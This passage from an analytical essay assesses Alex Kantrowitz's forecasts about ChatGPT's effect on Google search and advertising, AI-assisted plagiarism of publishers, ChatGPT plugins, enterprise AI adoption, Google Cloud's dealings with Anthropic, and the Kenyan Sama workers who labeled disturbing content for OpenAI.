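Kantrowitz gave several explanations for why ChatGPT did Google so little harm. In July 2024 he wrote that Google owed its position "as much to Generative AI's slow progress as its own innovations". In November 2025 he repeated that the technology had advanced more slowly than the hype suggested, with no "fast takeoff", and said this had given Google time to adjust.

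People used Google's search engine more in 2026, even though AI advanced quickly that year, with models beginning to solve famous open problems in mathematics. This suggests that slow AI progress was not what had protected Google. The company's revenue growth did slow, which it attributed partly to one of its own products.

Kantrowitz used "slow progress" to mean both slow improvement in the technology and slow change in people's habits. In 2024 he acknowledged in the next sentence that AI companies had built more powerful models into their chatbots, but said that people had not substituted them for search. Habits can stay the same even when the technology improves quickly, and a model that can prove a hard theorem has no great advantage in finding a plumber or a store's opening hours. Slow progress no longer explains why Google is doing well. It is still a plausible explanation for 2023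 to 2025, because Google needed those years to get from Bard to Gemini 3, and a much stronger ChatGPT in 2023 might have seriously hurt the company.

His argument about advertising has held up better. He wrote in 2025 that Google had spent decades building systems to make money from searches, while OpenAI sold no ads and so took up people's time without affecting Google's revenue. The advertising analyst Brian Wieser told him that "there is no competition, practically speaking," because the advertiser mattered, not the consumer. Kantrowitz expected OpenAI to start selling ads eventually but saw no immediate threat. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, told him that ChatGPT would "almost certainly" start charging in 2026 for the leads it generated.

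OpenAI started selling ads early in 2026, which gave the argument its first proper test. In less than 200 days, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure projects one of the busiest shopping days of the year over twelve months, so the $2 billion figure is a better guide. Advertising agencies had complained in August that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

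Google's search business was bringing in about $253 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. ChatGPT's ad revenue was around 1 percent of that, whichever of Friar's figures one uses. The 5 percent loss that Kantrowitz called huge would be nearly $13 billion, and ChatGPT's ads would fall far short of causing it even if all their revenue had come at Google's expense, which is unlikely. However, OpenAI reached this level in less than a year, and its ad business doubled between August and the holidays.

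Google's head start also seems to be worth less in a conversation with AI than beside a list of links, since AI Mode earns less. Landymore quoted Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, as saying that Google was turning the best business in the world into one that "doesn't have the same advantages".

The remaining explanation is Google's own AI products. Gemini and AI Mode gave people who wanted a chatbot a reason to stay with Google, which fits the growth in searches. Each search that moves from the old results page to AI Mode brings in less money, but for Google this is still better than losing the search to OpenAI. Google accepted this tradeoff sooner than Levie's warning about the innovator's dilemma would have suggested.

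### Publishers are a separate question

All of this concerns Google's income, and the websites Google sends readers to can fare differently. Google earns nothing directly from an ordinary click on a search result, but publishers depend on those clicks. When an AI answer satisfies the reader, a publisher can lose a visit while Google's revenue keeps rising.

Montti (2026) reported in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* that a study tracking more than 1,000 people found that AI Mode sends fewer clicks to other websites and that people disliked using it. The second finding fits poorly with Google's claim, which Kantrowitz passed on in 2025, that people were searching more because they liked the AI responses. Rijo reported that, according to Alphabet's filing, Google showed 14 percent fewer ads on its partners' sites. This could mean that fewer people visited those sites, or that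 publishers switched to other ad suppliers.

EMARKETER called the toll on the web as a whole uncertain, partly because AI companies keep changing how many links they show and how visible they make them. Kantrowitz's forecasts of December 2022 were about Google and its competitors, not publishers' traffic. When he wrote in 2024 that Google was thriving, and in 2025 that search was "stronger than ever", he was describing only how the company was doing.

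## Business use, copied writing and data workers in 2023

### The Rationalist

Besides losing clicks, publishers worried that AI would help other people copy their work. This happened to Kantrowitz less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release. On 13 January, he reported in *A Writer Used AI To Plagiarize Me. Now What?* (2023) that a new Substack newsletter called The Rationalist had copied analysis and writing from Big Technology. The original post, only days old, was about the "creator economy", the business of making a living from online content. The copy reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and drew more than 80 comments.

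Harrison Dupré reports in *Viral AI-Written Article Busted as Plagiarized* that The Rationalist had been live for a week and named only one author, "Petra". When some Hacker News readers found the prose odd, Petra told them that GPT-3, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and "a few other writing tools" had helped with the wording. Petra also said they were not a native English speaker, had wanted to avoid awkward sentences, and had not meant to plagiarize.

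That explains why Petra used AI, but not how Kantrowitz's sentences got into the article. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 before he wrote them, so the model could not have reproduced them from its training data. Somebody must have fed his post into the tools or copied from it directly. Petra may have believed that rewording another writer's article made it a new one, but this is a guess.

According to Kantrowitz, Substack promised to investigate and then decided that The Rationalist had broken none of its rules. He concluded on Twitter that once AI tools had remixed a writer's work, there was "pretty much nothing you can do to stop it". Substack's decision is poor evidence for that, because a platform can take down posts it hosts. In his article, he wrote more cautiously that the copying had outpaced the platforms' "ability, and perhaps willingness" to stop it.

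Kantrowitz also asked readers to imagine AI remixing the Financial Times' ten most-read stories of the day and offering them without a paywall, and he warned that "at a certain point, some publishers will cut corners." The forecast named no publishers and gave no date, so it could hardly have been wrong, and who ended up doing the copying is more interesting than whether it happened.

Sometimes an AI company did the copying. Nieman Lab, which covers digital journalism, quoted a 2024 test in which a journalist asked three chatbots about a story Wired had just published. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude replied that they could not access the article, while Perplexity produced a six-paragraph summary that closely followed the story's evidence and conclusions. This resembles the Financial Times scenario, except that no publisher was involved.

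Library Learning Space (2026) reports two cases from 2026. Nota, an AI-powered network of local news sites, closed abruptly after Poynter and Axios had notified its chief executive of multiple examples of copying. This case best matches Kantrowitz's warning. In the other case, readers noticed that a book review by the freelance journalist Alex Preston resembled an earlier one in The Guardian. Preston admitted drafting it with AI, which had included language from The Guardian's review, and The New York Times cut ties with him. His explanation is similar to Petra's but easier to believe, since a chatbot in 2026 can find earlier reviews on the web and borrow from them without telling the user.

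Somebody caught those two, but much copying probably goes unnoticed. On 23 September 2023 an anonymous blog posted *ChatGPT Served as a Preview, Workplace Artificial Intelligence Marks the True Revolution* (2023), a reworded copy of Kantrowitz's latest article, and nobody left a comment. TheWrap republished the original two days later, according to the date in its *Members Hub*. In the copy, Kantrowitz's phrase "most useful in the enterprise first" became "finds its primary utility within the realm of enterprise". The blogger also wrote in the first person about watching Microsoft's launch event in New York. The stilted synonyms suggest that software did the rewording.

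### APIs and plugins

In February 2023, Kantrowitz (2023) wrote in *Next Up For AI Chatbots* that the APIs behind the chatbots "were always the point". An API, or application programming interface, lets another company's software send requests to a model and use the replies, so a retailer can offer its own chatbot without training a model. The version republished as CMSWire's *Next Up for AI Chatbots* describes ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot as demos to sell other companies on the tools, "never the end product". Customer service, gaming and marketing looked like promising early uses.

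A summary of Slate's version, published on the Australian air force website The Runway, includes the bolder claim that sales of tools to developers will account for most of OpenAI's lifetime earnings. In late 2024 Matt Wood, an executive at the consulting firm PwC, told Kantrowitz he believed that spending on generative AI was split almost evenly between chatbots and APIs, with API use growing faster. His estimate covers the whole market, so it does not settle the claim about OpenAI, but it gives little support to the idea that the chatbots were only demos.

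By 7 April 2023, Kantrowitz had already revised the idea that the demos were "never the end product". "Something funny happened along the way", he wrote in *As AI Gets Better, Could It Swallow The Companies Building With It?* (2023), and the demos had become "destinations themselves". The full text is in Prajapati's repost, *What ChatGPT's "iPhone Moment" Looks Like*. Whatever OpenAI intended, the later description has proved much more accurate, since ChatGPT now has a very large audience and sells its own advertising.

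The April article was prompted by plugins, which OpenAI had announced on 23 March. They let outside companies offer their services inside a ChatGPT conversation. A user could ask for a recipe and have the ingredients added to an Instacart order, look for a table through OpenTable, or search for flights with Kayak. Some people called this ChatGPT's "iPhone moment", with the chatbot as the operating system and the plugins as its apps. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, thought the feature could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups".

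Kantrowitz took the first possibility seriously. He reasoned that an iPhone doesn't learn to do what its apps do, whereas ChatGPT shares a single interface with its plugins and keeps getting smarter. A task-management app would matter less if ChatGPT remembered users' deadlines, and Kayak might become unnecessary if the AI learned to search travel sites. Rishi Jaluria, a software analyst at RBC Capital Markets, expected OpenAI to support a generation of startups, but told Kantrowitz that in the long term a company's value proposition "could just go entirely away".

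OpenAI blocked new ChatGPT plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT, replaced plugins, and apps and connectors later replaced GPTs as the way to link outside services. In July 2026 OpenAI renamed its App Directory the Plugin Directory, as Timms (2026) reports in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*.

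The iPhone comparison was premature, although OpenAI plainly still wants outside services inside ChatGPT. Developers who built for it in 2023 ran into a simpler problem than the one Kantrowitz described. OpenAI made their work obsolete by replacing the system they had built for, without having to absorb their products. His warning is harder to judge. AI agents can now operate websites, the condition he attached to the Kayak example, but we can't tell from that how much business Kayak has lost to them.

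### The workplace

The September article that the anonymous blogger copied appeared after Microsoft and Google had introduced AI tools, two days apart, to help office workers with meetings, email, travel and keeping up with projects. In TheWrap's *The Generative AI War Is Being Waged in the Workplace*, Kantrowitz judged that the technology was proving useful to businesses first, "with broader consumer adoption perhaps to follow".

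He still thought so in December 2024 because businesses "have problems that people don't", according to Big Technology's *Enterprise AI is Moving Fast*. A company's knowledge is scattered among employees and computer systems, and there is often too much for anyone to read. A language model can process it and pick out the useful parts. He compared business AI to the BlackBerry, the office device that showed what smartphones could do before the iPhone.

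The argument explains why companies were interested, but it has a very large exception. He wrote that consumer adoption had been slow "outside of ChatGPT", but ChatGPT was the product that most consumers used, and they didn't wait to be introduced to it at work. ChatGPT is also hard to classify as a business or consumer product, since the same person may use it for a sales report and a dinner recipe.

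Between those two articles, Kantrowitz published two more doubtful ones. After a week with Amazon's AI team and its partners in July 2024, he wrote in Big Technology's *The AI Revolution Is Meeting Reality* that companies were eager to build with generative AI but were struggling with expensive models, messy data and the difficulty of changing how people worked. Only 21 percent of companies in a survey by the research firm Gartner had generative AI in production, while the rest were piloting or exploring it. Wood, then still at Amazon, told him that progress would "feel a lot more incremental than we're probably used to".

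A few days later, in *The End Of Investors' GenAI Honeymoon*, Kantrowitz (2024) discussed a skeptical Goldman Sachs report in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that any transformative application would take hold within ten years. The venture capital firm Sequoia had calculated that AI needed $600 billion in revenue to earn back what investors had spent so far. Chevron's chief information officer was still looking for an application that would be valuable to the company. Kantrowitz himself thought generative AI had made some tasks more efficient but had not yet delivered on its bigger promises of helping with scientific breakthroughs, acting as an agent and reasoning through requests.

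That was a fair description of July 2024, but it soon became outdated. By September he was writing about o1, an OpenAI model that could "reason through really hard problems", and in October he reported "real returns" from generative AI in supply chains, according to the summaries in TheWrap's *Artificial Intelligence*. Agents are now in common use, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

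He had also written that the next generation of models would "have to deliver major improvements or the questioning will build". The models did improve enormously, but the questioning continued. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Better models have evidently not been enough to produce the returns that investors were asking about in 2024.

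The use of AI at work has spread further than profit from it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16 percent used it daily. Census Bureau figures look much lower. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms.

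The two results are compatible because one is a share of workers and the other is a share of businesses, most of which are small. If three shops have five employees each, a factory has 85, and only the factory uses AI, then a quarter of the businesses use it, but as many as 85 percent of the workers might. Employees may also use a chatbot that their employer never bought. Gartner's 21 percent and the Census Bureau's quarter don't show that adoption has barely moved since 2024, because the two surveys asked different groups of companies about different things.

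On this evidence, Kantrowitz was right that offices would be an important market and, in 2024, that companies would find the work slow. He forecast almost nothing about jobs. When he noted in July 2024 that AI had automated some work in customer service and coding, he was describing the present. The anonymous copy of his September 2023 article includes a remark that the new office tools might calm fears about employment. He probably wrote something similar in different words, but the remark is about people's fears and doesn't predict how many will lose their jobs.

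### Google Cloud and Anthropic

His best-documented business story of 2023 was about the computing power that AI companies rent. On a Saturday night in mid-September, a senior Google engineer told more than 50 colleagues that Google Cloud was failing Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. A cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips was slow and unstable, and Google's managers ordered seven-day workweeks for a month to repair it. TheWrap's *Google's AI Business Finds Itself at a Crossroads* bases this account on internal documents that Big Technology reviewed.

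One week after the repair effort began, Anthropic announced an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon, whose cloud service would become its main provider for critical work. Google had paid about $300 million for a tenth of Anthropic less than a year before. Kantrowitz reported that the Amazon deal had been in the works long before, and that a person familiar with the matter called it unrelated to the faulty chips.

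Kantrowitz asked whether Google would lose cloud customers because it also built competing models, and whether it could reinvent search and serve other businesses at the same time. He wrote that Google might manage everything at once, but that it would "risk being outflanked" by companies with easier choices.

Amazon strengthened its position at first. In November 2024 Anthropic named it the primary partner for training as well as cloud services, in a deal that raised Amazon's total investment to $8 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. But Google kept its AI customers. By late 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed major deals to use its cloud, and Kantrowitz reported that the cloud division's third-quarter revenue had risen 35 percent in a year to $15.15 billion. That quarterly revenue doubled over the following year.

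Ojha reports in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic has since committed to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years and up to $100 billion with Amazon over ten. The Google commitment averages $40 billion a year, about two-thirds of Google Cloud's annualized revenue in late 2025. These are promises rather than revenue, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Still, competition between their models did not drive Anthropic away from Google. The new Google commitment is for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, whereas the cluster that failed in 2023 ran on Nvidia chips.

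### The workers in Nairobi

The guardrails that Kantrowitz admired at ChatGPT's launch depended partly on people who read disturbing text for a living. Perrigo (2023) was the first to report this, in TIME magazine in January 2023. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labeled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo relied on hundreds of pages of internal documents and anonymous accounts from four workers.

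Four months later, on 19 May, Kantrowitz (2023) described two people who had done this work in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*. Richard Mathenge joined Sama in 2021 and identified people and vehicles in images for self-driving cars before leading a team on the OpenAI project. Mophat Okinyi, who checked the team's labels, told Kantrowitz that reading the material had left him with insomnia, depression and panic attacks. His wife left him after she saw him change. Both men considered the counseling inadequate, and Mathenge said the counselor was unqualified. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counseling and opt out of any task without penalty.

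The two articles explain the purpose of the labels differently. Kantrowitz linked them to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on ranked replies. Mathenge's team instead sorted passages into categories such as child sexual abuse material, erotic content and nonsexual content, the kind of labeling used to train a detector.

Perrigo's explanation fits that work better, and OpenAI confirmed it to TIME. A detector learns from thousands of labeled passages which language patterns go with each category, and can then assess text it has never seen. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT, where it could catch abusive replies before they reached the user. The company also used the work to help remove such material from its training data, so later models would have less of it to imitate. A detector reproduces its labelers' judgments, and some of those were difficult to make. One worker asked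 OpenAI whether a story in which a victim's consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the documents TIME saw record no answer.

Kantrowitz wrote that the team's work was "indeed effective", since ChatGPT now refuses to write the scenes they had labeled. The labels probably helped, but the refusals alone cannot prove it, because OpenAI also used human rankings to teach ChatGPT to turn down requests. A user cannot tell which method produced a refusal.

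Kantrowitz reported that OpenAI believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, while Mathenge said he and his colleagues earned about $1 and sometimes less. According to the contracts that TIME reviewed, $12.50 was the rate OpenAI paid Sama as a company, rather than a wage. Sama said that it also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

TIME reported that junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and that those who checked their work took home up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid the most. TIME's figures are more reliable because its reporter had seen payslips.

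Mathenge's lower figure may refer to basic pay. Junior labelers got about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. At nine hours a day, five days a week, or roughly 195 hours a month, that is 87 cents an hour in basic pay and $1.23 with the bonus. The figure under Kantrowitz's headline, "less than $1 per hour", is therefore too low for total pay, and it also overstates what Mathenge told him. The correction makes little difference to the workers' complaint, because even $1.23 was below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi.

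Kantrowitz says little about how the project ended. OpenAI told him that it had asked Sama about working conditions and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. *The Horrific Content a Kenyan Worker Had to See While Training ChatGPT* (2023), the version published in Slate, dates OpenAI's inquiry to early 2022. TIME reported that Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in February 2022, some of them illegal in the United States, and canceled all its OpenAI work within weeks. Sama blamed instructions that OpenAI had added after the work began, while OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four employees said their managers had given another reason, a critical TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

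The cancellation spared the workers further harm, but most moved to projects without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them told TIME. Mathenge and Okinyi were proud of having made ChatGPT safer, and they later joined other workers in petitioning Kenya's government to investigate their conditions, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Kenya ChatGPT content moderators decry toll of AI model training*.
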